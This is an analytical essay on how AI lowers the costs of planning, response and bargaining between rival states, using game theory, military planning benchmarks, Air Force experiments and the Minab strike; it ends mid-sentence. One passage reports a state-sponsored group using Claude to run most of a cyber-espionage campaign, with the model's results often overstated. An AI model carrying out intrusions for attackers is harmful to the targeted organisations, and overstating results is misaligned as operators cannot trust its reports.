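# How AI changes the costs of planning, reacting, monitoring and persuading in strategic competition

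## What frictions are and how they restrain rivals

Strategic competition is the long contest in which states that see each other as rivals seek advantage in arms, technology, alliances and influence. Governments often make the moves they want late, or never, because those moves take work. Military staffs have to draw up plans, and intelligence services have to find out what the other side is doing. A government that wants to build up has to win over its legislature and its allies. One that wants to stop a race has to negotiate terms with its rival and find a way to check that the rival keeps to them. AI systems can now do part of this work. Whether that speeds up a race or makes it easier to end depends on which parts of the work take less effort, and for whom.

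### What counts as a friction

A friction is a practical obstacle or delay between wanting to make a move and making it. Overcoming it can take money, but more often it takes staff hours, months of waiting or political effort.

Friction includes the years that a naval staff spends deciding which destroyer to order and that a minister spends winning the money for it, but not the price the shipyard charges. The boundary between friction and price is blurry in places (a shipyard's waiting list is arguably both), but it is clear enough to work with. Friction also differs from incentives, meaning what each side would gain or lose from each outcome if it could move freely. A country with no use for a larger fleet won't build one even if there is no friction. AI may greatly reduce the staff work behind a fleet without changing the steel and crews it needs or the reasons for wanting it.

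In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" more narrowly, to mean whatever makes a war go worse in the field than on paper, such as bad weather, tired men and lost orders. He was describing the execution of an existing plan. The wider sense also includes everything that comes before execution, from thinking of the plan to getting permission for it.

Some frictions have large effects although nobody designed them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior security officials, gives the example that scientific progress has always needed people. That need set the pace of advances and forced states to invest heavily. It also let rivals see some of each other's work, because a government cannot easily hire thousands of physicists in secret, and the paper considers this transparency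 useful for stability. The paper argues from history and does not measure these effects, and it describes scientists as deeply divided over how much AI will change them.

### Transaction costs, from Coase to Keohane

Economists have studied frictions for much longer, under the name of transaction costs. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production, and answered that markets are costly to use. *The Essential Ronald Coase* (Fraser Institute, 2023) gives his definition, "the cost of using the price system", and two of his examples: finding out what prices are, and negotiating a separate contract for every transaction. A firm lowers these costs, but doesn't remove them, by replacing many short contracts with a few longer ones. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase described his contribution as getting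 economists to include features of the economy so obvious that they had tended to overlook them.

Coase's other famous paper, *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), deals with businesses whose activities harm their neighbours. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane illustrates its reasoning with a paint factory whose soot lands on the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry can protect itself for $20,000 by drying indoors, and the factory can stop the soot for $10,000. If the law makes the factory liable, the factory spends the $10,000. If the law instead lets it pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to clean up, leaving both better off. The soot stops in both cases, and the law affects only who pays to stop it.

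This result became the Coase theorem. Medema (2020) recounts in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase did not intend to offer a theorem, and that he used costless bargains as a convenient fiction to show what was wrong with the accepted theory of such harms.

*The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) argues that states often fail to make agreements that would benefit them all, because world politics meets none of the theorem's three conditions. There is no world government to settle who is liable, information is expensive and some governments have much more of it than others, and organising a deal and compensating the losers often costs a great deal. A state that suffers from a neighbour's build-up is in the laundry's position, since under sovereignty nobody will make the neighbour pay. If the conditions held, the theorem would predict a great deal of cooperation, and the state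 should be able to buy the neighbour off. Keohane argues that it usually cannot, and he attributes this to the setting rather than the actors, who may be perfectly rational.

A lack of information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, as it does in the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only a discounted price, so owners of good cars keep them. A government that cannot tell a sincere offer of restraint from a trick discounts the offer in the same way.

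Keohane adds that frictionless bargaining among more than two parties can prevent agreement, because some member of any coalition could always do better in another, so the parties keep renegotiating without end. He also notes that governments can raise frictions on purpose. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, discouraged discriminatory deals by justifying retaliation against them, and made permitted deals easier to negotiate by providing a forum and rules. Realist critics such as Joseph Grieco object that states also care about who gains more from a deal, a worry that easier negotiation does not remove. This objection fairly limits the theory, especially in military matters, but high frictions can still block a deal that both sides want.

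### Arms races and two games

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up because the other does or may, so it does not require an aggressor. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid Germany's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain intended it to.

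Game theory offers two simple pictures of such a rivalry. In both, each side chooses to restrain itself or to build up, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, with 4 the best and 1 the worst. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds up |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds up | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by building up whatever B does (4 rather than 3 if B holds back, 2 rather than 1 if B builds), and the same holds for B. So both build and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 that comes with mutual restraint. Jervis found a British army memorandum from 1903 with nearly the same reasoning about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, Britain would gain; if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off; if both did, they would spend a lot of money and be no better off. The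 memorandum recommended building and left out the possibility that neither side would build.

In a coordination game, each side's best move is to match the other's. Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can spoil the hunt for the rest by leaving to chase a rabbit.

| Coordination game | B restrains | B builds up |
|---|---|---|
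| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds up | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now both sides' first choice, and it is stable because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because a side that switches to restraint alone drops from a payoff of 2 to 1. Which outcome the rivals reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, restraint gives A an average payoff of 1 + 3p and racing gives 2 + p, so A does at least as well with restraint only if p is at least one half.

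A rivalry can change from one game to another. Jervis notes that if a race becomes so dangerous that both sides building is the worst outcome for each, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't back down. He adds that restraint is also possible in the prisoner's dilemma if the game repeats indefinitely, because a side that cheats now may face consequences later.

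Frictions enter these tables in two places, the first of which is the build-up itself. Suppose the payoffs are amounts, and the work of planning, recruiting and persuading subtracts 1.5 from the payoff of each side that builds. In the prisoner's dilemma, building then gives 2.5 if the other side restrains itself and 0.5 if it builds, while restraint gives 3 and 1. Restraint is now better in both cases, so the race does not start. A friction of less than 1 would not have been enough. In the coordination game, even a small friction helps, because it lowers the trust that restraint requires. A friction of 0.5 on building lowers the threshold from one half to one quarter.

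Friction can also affect the agreement itself. In the prisoner's dilemma with no friction on building, suppose that mutual restraint requires a treaty which costs each side 1.5 to negotiate and check. This lowers the value of restraint from 3 to 1.5 for each side. Racing is worth 2, so they keep racing, even though both would sign a treaty that cost nothing. If the cost falls to 0.5, restraint is worth 2.5 and the treaty is better than racing. The treaty must still withstand the temptation to cheat. This is the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when one will later gain by breaking it.

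So frictions slow build-ups and they also block agreements, and a technology that lowers frictions in general pushes in both directions at once.

### When a cheaper move changes the choice

A state picks the option with the highest value after costs, so a saving changes its behaviour only if it puts a different option on top. Suppose a build-up is worth 6 to a state and costs 5 to organise, while restraint is worth 3 and costs 1. The state chooses restraint, and would still choose it if the cost of the build-up fell to 4.5.

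| | Build-up | Restraint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Restraint |
| Both costs fall by 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Restraint |
| Both costs fall by 80% | 6 − 1 = 5 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | Build-up |

When both costs fall by 1, the state is better off but behaves as before. When both fall by 80%, the cost of the build-up drops by 4 and the cost of restraint by only 0.8, which more than closes the gap of 1 between the two options. They are level at 2.25 when costs fall by 25%, and any larger cut favours the build-up.

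In general, the ranking flips when the savings on the losing option exceed those on the winning one by at least the gap in their net value. A proportional cut in effort always saves the most on the option that takes the most work. If the laborious option had been a treaty, worth 6 and taking 5 in effort, and the easy one a small build-up, worth 3 and taking 1, the same 80% cut would have led the state to choose the treaty.

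*Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (Ercole, 2026) makes the same point about hospitals. Ercole asks why AI tools that save time on the wards have done so little for hospitals as a whole. In his model, each ward either reports its free beds or hides them. Reporting brings the ward new patients and more risk, and when the other wards hide their beds, one ward's reporting barely improves the flow of patients, so each ward does best by hiding its beds too. AI that drafts discharge summaries or referral letters saves effort, but hiding beds remains the better choice as long as its payoff plus the effort saved is at least as large as the same sum for reporting. (Ercole prints the inequality with minus signs, though a saving should add to a payoff; his explanation in words is right.) Unless the tool specifically favours reporting, the wards work faster but still hide their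 beds.

Ercole's argument is stylised, with no hospital data behind the payoffs, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on both options bringing the ward almost the same benefit, which may not hold in arms competition. Only the costs separate his options, and reporting would still be the more costly one after an 80% cut to every cost. The build-up in the example above overtakes restraint because it was worth twice as much to begin with and only its cost held it back. Lower costs are dangerous, or useful, where a government already badly wants something but has been unable to organise it.

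### Three questions to ask of every friction

When AI might lower a friction, it helps to ask which actor and which move it would fall for, and whether it would fall equally for the actor's rival.

Analysts often need to specify which part of a state a friction affects, because an AI tool may save time for a planning staff and do nothing for the legislature that has to approve the plan. Which actors benefit also depends on who has access to the technology. Pruet and colleagues describe one future in which useful military AI needs so much computing power that only the United States and perhaps China can build it, and another in which the barriers are so low that small groups could develop destabilising capabilities.

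A system that compares options for an attack may also compare options for a treaty, but nothing guarantees that it helps equally with both. Reducing one friction can also create another. *The Coasean Singularity*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), studies AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf. The economists expect these agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper, but they also expect new frictions, including congestion and prices that sellers deliberately make hard to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question, and there is even less reason to assume a clear gain between governments that want to deceive each other.

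Equality between the rivals is the least intuitive of the three, because an equal fall in friction can harm both. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a friction of 1.5 on building up, both sides restrain themselves and get 3. If AI lowers that friction to 0.3 for both, building up becomes the better move whatever the other side does, and each gets 1.7 instead of 3. If the friction falls only for A, A builds up and gets 3.7, while B restrains itself and gets 1, because building up would still bring it only 0.5. The unequal fall doesn't cause a race in this example, but a government that expects to end up in B's position has a strong reason to get the technology first.

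### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

Frictions in bargaining also affect whether states go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a deal could give both sides what they expect from war without the cost of fighting it. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 on average to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p and the costs of war are a for A and b for B, as shares of what is at stake, both prefer any deal that gives A between p − a and p + b. Fearon shows that this bargaining range exists whenever the issue is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. He argues that the security dilemma alone does not explain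 war, because it gives states a reason to arm but no reason to miss a deal that both would prefer.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. If each side is certain of winning, each holds out for $80 of the $100, and no split can satisfy both. The second is that states cannot commit themselves to a deal that one of them would later want to break. Fearon found a third reason, that some issues cannot be divided, less persuasive, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but not as sufficient, so whether a particular war starts depends partly on chance. The costs of fighting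 create the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If war cost each side $5 instead of $20, that range would shrink from between $30 and $70 to between $45 and $55. A deal would still be possible, but there would be less room for misjudging the other side. Some of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would lower the political costs of war, which would narrow the range in the same way.

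AI could change several frictions between rivals: how much work planning takes, how long it takes to respond, and how hard it is to see what the other side is doing, check an agreement, persuade people and make promises that hold. It may leave other frictions alone or make them worse.

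## Planning: finding and comparing courses of action

Planning effort is the work of coming up with options, predicting how the other side will respond to each, and assigning people and equipment to the best one. Suppose a government asks its air staff how it could close a rival's airfield for two days. The staff might list a missile strike on the runway, a cyberattack on the fuel pumps, and a threat that keeps the aircraft on the ground. For each option, they estimate whether the rival would repair the damage overnight, give way, or hit back somewhere else. Then they look for aircraft, tankers and crews for the best option, and check that no other mission needs them at the same time.

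Planning is different from deciding quickly. A minister can take a month to approve a plan that has been ready for years, or ten minutes to approve one that nobody has thought through. The time available for such decisions in a crisis is a separate friction. Planning is also different from carrying out the plan. A good plan may let twenty aircraft do the work of thirty, but it cannot supply the aircraft.

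### The steps of a military plan

Armed forces split planning into fixed steps, so one can ask which steps AI can do. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe four steps. They and most armed forces use "course of action" to mean one candidate plan that staff compare with others.

| Step | What people do | What AI does now |
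|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Staff state the problem, the limits, the known facts and the assumptions | Drafts briefs, with large gaps |
| Course-of-action development | Staff draft candidate plans | Drafts tactical options within seconds or minutes, in experiments |
| Course-of-action analysis | Staff play each plan against the enemy's likely replies | Little public evidence |
| Decision | The commander picks a plan | Ranks some options; people choose |

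Intelligence staff support all four steps by studying the terrain and the enemy's strength and forecasting the enemy's courses of action. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, warn that a wrong forecast can spoil every plan that relies on it. They also found few public evaluations of systems that cover the whole process, because armed forces keep the details secret. The evidence is therefore fragmentary, mostly American and mostly about small tactical problems.

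The evidence is thinnest on how well AI can predict an adversary's replies. On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force, said the department would use the same AI tools to explore options for its own side and for the simulated enemy in wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). A year earlier, the Air Force had asked industry for AI agents that could stand in for every unit in a game. But Niewood admitted that the service does not really know how to model the confusion of battle, even for its own forces, and that adversaries may think differently. China is particularly hard to model because it has not recently fought a major regional war that American analysts could watch.

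### Reading the situation: MA-Bench

Mission analysis comes before anyone proposes a plan, and an omission there carries through to every later step. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twenty language models do it in ten fictional crises. A packet of ten to twelve documents described each crisis, including orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. As in real packets, some reports are unconfirmed and some figures do not match. The models read each packet and wrote a brief of at most 3,000 words. Another AI model then graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items that military planning experts had written for the ten crises.

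The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that could be answered from a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that called for a judgment not stated in any document. In one scenario, about protecting civilians in Cuba, a brief listed the regime's weaknesses and, elsewhere, called for publishing evidence of killings. It did not explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, although all the necessary facts were available.

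About six in ten failures were omissions like this one, which are hard to spot because checking each sentence of a brief doesn't reveal what is missing. Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The models did best on the limits the commander must respect (72%) and worst on the information the commander still needs (31%) and the decisions ahead (38%). Giving five of the models more time to reason changed their scores by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and did not always improve them.

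MA-Bench has no human baseline, so the 62% figure cannot show that models do worse than a planning staff, which would also miss things. A planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used their experts' time on the grading items instead. The grading is also imperfect. Four trained planners agreed with each other only moderately, and the AI grader matched their majority on 78% of the verdicts where they reached one. Still, a model can draft a brief in one response, and a team that starts from that draft may save much of the week if it knows to look for what is missing.

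The developer of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, had deliberately added a content filter, which cut off nine of the model's briefs in two of the test's ten crises. Such a filter makes planning harder only for those who depend on that model.

### Generating options: the Air Force experiments

In the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies and an in-house team build planning tools, and military crews work on the same kinds of problem. A larger successor, MASH, chained several tools together.

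| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Part of battle management | Baseline | About seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Draft full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of options valid | Under 1 minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
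| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning functions in a row | One crew: one task in 50–60 minutes | Same crew: five or six tasks in that time |

The gain in speed is large in every round, but the evidence on quality is less consistent. In the official account of DASH-2, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle management programme, told reporters that not all of the AI options would have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) includes his example of a subtle error, a plan that did not allow for the right kind of sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and Henley mentions a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the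 share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Subtle errors matter more when there are many options. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. An officer who spent one minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours, whereas people had written three options by hand in a quarter of an hour. In practice the officer would check only a few and would have to trust the software to pick which ones.

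DASH-3 produced the most striking comparison, with figures reported by Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, was also the most careful about it. He explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the AI tools all received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it when time ran short. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them, so the 19-minute figure leaves out some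 of the staff work.

The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for people in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, on familiar problems as well as unfamiliar ones. People had to add weather effects by hand because of limits in the simulation. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

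Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, to use an illustrative figure, the whole process would take 247 minutes. Cutting one step to a single minute would save 7% of that time, and cutting three steps that far would save 22%. MASH is therefore a more useful test than its predecessors, as it joined three functions: working out what can be done about a target, ranking the means, and adding the supporting forces. The five- or sixfold gain comes from one captain's description of one crew (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysts were still working through the data, and that early trends matched the earlier gains in speed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

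DASH and MA-Bench test different tasks, so the 97% result in one is compatible with the 62% result in the other. A DASH tool receives a stated problem and tables of aircraft, weapons and probabilities, and searches for combinations that fit. A model in MA-Bench has to work out what the problem is from documents that leave much unsaid. AI has made the search very fast, but a search based on an incomplete understanding of the situation will produce plans that solve the wrong problem.

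### How the work divides between AI and people

An espionage case provides a rare estimate of how much of the work AI and people each did in a real state-sponsored operation. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to break into computer networks. Anthropic identified the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

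People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scouting a network to attacking it and the final choice of what to steal. The group's software used Claude to break each operation into small jobs and hand them out to other copies of the model. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

The 80–90% covers planning and a large amount of execution. If operators' hours were the only limit, and each operation needed only 10–20% of the human effort it used to, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. The gain was probably smaller, because the model's results were often overstated and operators had to check them.

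### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States has also used AI planning tools in open war. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose targets and coordinate strikes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it included Claude, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for striking them. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

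One of the targets was a school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children.

The fullest account of the causes comes from officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke to reporters anonymously. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images showed new walls and separate entrances by about 2017. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The officials said that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. The administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. The defence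 secretary had also cut the units that look for risks to civilians by roughly 90%. Central Command's own unit had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people for feeding outdated information into the system. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding on the strike by itself.

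The Pentagon's inquiry, which began in March 2026, could settle some of this, but its findings remain unpublished. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. By September the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, according to officials cited by the Los Angeles Times. In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the defence secretary's advisers had told staff to withhold the findings until after 3 November at the earliest. They were still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

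The present evidence doesn't show that AI caused the strike. The false record was years older than the war, and a slower staff working from the same database could have made the same mistake. But staff used to spend hours compiling target lists, and as an unintended side effect they looked at each target for longer. Once software compiles the lists, that scrutiny has to come from a separate check that somebody must decide to staff. If a civilian-harm review took half an hour per target (an invented figure), 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or five days for ten reviewers working ten-hour days.

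Software may also reduce that cost. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

### Looking further ahead than a rival

So far, the gains have been that staff can draft more options, faster. AI might also let one side see further ahead than the other. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions a planner can look ahead and still judge consequences reliably, given noisy information and limited time and computing power. They combine this with the idea of a trap, a move that looks attractive at first and turns out badly only after a certain number of steps, called the trap depth. Their example is a reorganisation of logistics, and the invented case below adds detail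 to it.

State B is thinking of moving its naval fuel from an inland depot to a port near a disputed strait. The last column shows how much better or worse off B is than if it had left the fuel inland.

| Step | Move | Change for B | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B closes the inland depot and moves the fuel to the port | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | A sends patrol ships towards the port | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | B bases its fleet at the port | +3 | 4 |
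| 4 | A blocks the channel that tankers use | −3 | 1 |
| 5 | B has to rebuild the inland depot | −4 | −3 |

A planner who looks three steps ahead sees a gain of 4 and makes the move. A planner who looks four steps ahead still sees a gain of 1. Only a planner who looks five steps ahead sees the loss of 3 and leaves the fuel where it is. B looks three steps ahead, so it won't notice the danger at step 5 until it reaches step 3, when the inland depot is already gone.

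The trap depth here is five, so lengthening B's horizon from three steps to four has no effect, but lengthening it to five changes the outcome. Pruet and colleagues conclude that the link between computing power and military options can be discontinuous. A state's lead in planning may bring no visible advantage for years and then suddenly allow moves that its rival cannot see through.

When planning takes less effort, setting traps also becomes more tempting. Suppose preparing the blockade uses resources worth 1 to A, and A gains 3 if B falls for it, which happens with probability q. The trap is worth 3q − 1 to A, so A should set it only if q is above one third. If AI cuts the resources needed to 0.3, q only has to be above one in ten. Pruet and colleagues warn that such traps could spread even between states that don't want to escalate. But if B's own tools let it look five steps ahead,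 q falls close to zero and the trap isn't worth setting in either case. The danger comes from the difference in how far ahead A and B can look, and it shrinks if both sides improve.

This result is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how far ahead real planners look. Real rivals also do not take turns in a game with known moves. If B's staff can predict each of A's moves correctly 70% of the time, they will foresee both of A's moves in the table only 49% of the time, and more computing power will not help if their errors come from knowing too little about A. The MA-Bench results are consistent with this. The benchmark does not measure planning depth, but the models did worst on the parts of a brief that require identifying upcoming decisions.

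### Does cheaper planning lead to more hostile moves?

One simple argument is that skilled planning used to be scarce, and now that AI makes it easy to obtain, states will pursue hostile options they used to leave alone.

Planning was scarce if a mission analysis takes a team a week and a single tasking takes a crew an hour, but removing that limit would not necessarily change what a state does. A government that wants a larger fleet waits mainly for shipyards and money. In the Iran war, the administration had demanded the assault and the forces to carry it out already existed, so faster target lists may explain some of its pace and size but not the decision to attack. The argument that easier planning changes what states do is much more convincing for espionage, where skilled people's time is a large part of the cost. Even where planning is the main limit, an armed force may be slow to use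 the new tools. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared such a force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

At present, AI reduces the work of drafting tactical options from well-prepared data. It helps less when staff have to make sense of a confused situation, and checking its drafts can take up the time it saves.

Whether more options lead to more hostile moves depends on how attractive restraint is. Suppose each hostile option a staff draws up has a 10% chance of looking better to the government than doing nothing. With three options, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten it is 65%. So a longer list can make a government more likely to act even if the average option on it is no better than before. The calculation assumes that the options are independent, so ten variants of one airstrike should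 count as one option. If restraint is clearly better than anything a staff could devise, as it usually is between nuclear powers, each option's chance is close to zero and a longer list barely matters. The experiments so far have mostly used the tools to generate ways to strike or manoeuvre, rather than concessions or treaties.

Mistakes also tend to rise to the top of a long list of options. Suppose a tool produces 300 options and 97% are valid, which leaves nine bad ones. If those nine are bad because the software overlooked a constraint, such as the range of a tanker, they will often look quicker and cheaper than the valid ones. A commander who picks the best-looking option may then have much more than a 3% chance of picking a bad one. This makes AI planning less useful than one would expect from the number of options, and it means a government may start something dangerous in the belief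 that it will work.

Finally, defenders can use the same tools. The US Air Force intends to use them to play the enemy, and a staff that can list its rival's best attacks can prepare for them, which may discourage an attack that would otherwise have looked promising. But precautions cost money, and an attacker needs only one unguarded option. If better planning reveals ten possible attacks and the defender can afford to guard against six, it can choose the worst six but must leave the other four open. Planning on both sides therefore favours the defender most when precautions are cheap, as with scattering aircraft among several airfields, and least when each one needs new equipment.

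## Response time: when faster answers support restraint

Faster planning helps the side responding to a move as well as the side making it. A government gains less from a breakout if its rival will respond soon, so the prospect of a quick response can keep both sides restrained even when neither trusts the other. How quick the response must be depends on how much the government would gain before it comes.

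### Detecting, deciding and acting

Response time is the time a state takes to detect a rival's move, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose A and B have both stopped building missile launchers, and B secretly starts again. A's analysts take five months to notice the new sites, which is the detection lag. A's cabinet takes a month to choose a response, and its launcher factory takes two months to restart. A's response time is therefore eight months, during which B builds alone.

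AI is likely to shorten these stages unevenly. Software that scans satellite images might cut detection from five months to three. Planning tools like those in the Air Force experiments might halve the cabinet's month, if the ministers were waiting for staff work and not for each other. The factory would still take two months, unless A has kept it ready or chooses a response that doesn't require one, such as sanctions. The total would fall to five and a half months, with most of the reduction coming from faster detection.

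A and B each restrain the other by being able to respond quickly. A government that wants its rival to hold back therefore has reason to shorten its response time and to let the rival know how short it is. If B thinks A needs a year to respond when A needs only five months, B may break out and start a race that neither side wanted.

### The longest lag that restraint can survive

Suppose each side receives a steady benefit of c a year while both hold back, t a year while its own breakout goes unanswered, and p a year while both race. The benefit t is larger than c, and c is larger than p. Each side discounts future benefits at a rate r and responds to the other's breakout after a lag L.

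Holding back for ever is worth c/r. Breaking out brings t until the rival responds and p afterwards, which is worth

[t(1 − e^(−rL)) + p·e^(−rL)] / r.

Restraint is at least as good as a breakout if c ≥ t − (t − p)e^(−rL). Solving for L gives the longest lag at which restraint holds:

L ≤ ln[(t − p)/(t − c)] / r.

With c = 3, t = 5, p = 1 and r = 1 a year, the limit is ln 2, or 0.69 years, which is 8.3 months. A response time of eight months is just short enough. The limit falls quickly as an unanswered breakout becomes more valuable:

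| Yearly payoff of an unanswered breakout (t) | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13.2 months |
| 5 | 8.3 months |
| 9 | 3.5 months |
| 21 | 1.3 months |

Suppose AI cuts A's response time from eight months to five and a half, but also raises t from 5 to 9 because a state that gets ahead can now do more with its lead. A responds faster, but restraint fails because the limit has dropped to three and a half months. A shorter response time helps only if it shrinks faster than the time a state needs to benefit from an advantage.

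At a discount rate of 1 a year, a benefit one year away is worth only 37% as much as the same benefit today. That rate is very high for a state, though perhaps not for a government that expects to lose office. At 10% a year, both limits are ten times as long, at 6.9 and 2.9 years, but the increase in t still shortens the limit by nearly 60%.

The formula also assumes that a breakout yields benefits at the full rate from the first day. Stolen software may do that, but a warship provides no benefit until it is at sea. If the extra benefit starts at zero and grows steadily, halving the response lag cuts the total gain to about a quarter, so fast responses work especially well against advantages that build slowly.

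The assumption that the lead disappears once the rival responds is more worrying. If the side that broke out keeps a lasting advantage worth 1 a year, it gets 2 instead of 1 during the race that follows, and the limit on the response lag falls from 8.3 months to just under five. If the advantage is worth 2 a year, a race with a head start is as good as mutual restraint, and no lag is short enough to support restraint. A breakout may even become decisive, in which case the limit is the time the rival has to respond before that happens. This limit matters most in a verified pause.

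### A race with a risk of disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which leads last and racing can ruin both sides. They wrote after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. The two economists ask whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

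Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and its surrounding institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is between zero and one. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Firms that pace stay exactly on the threshold, so they run no risk but grow more slowly than if they raced.

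If the hazard is constant, it determines which behaviour is stable:

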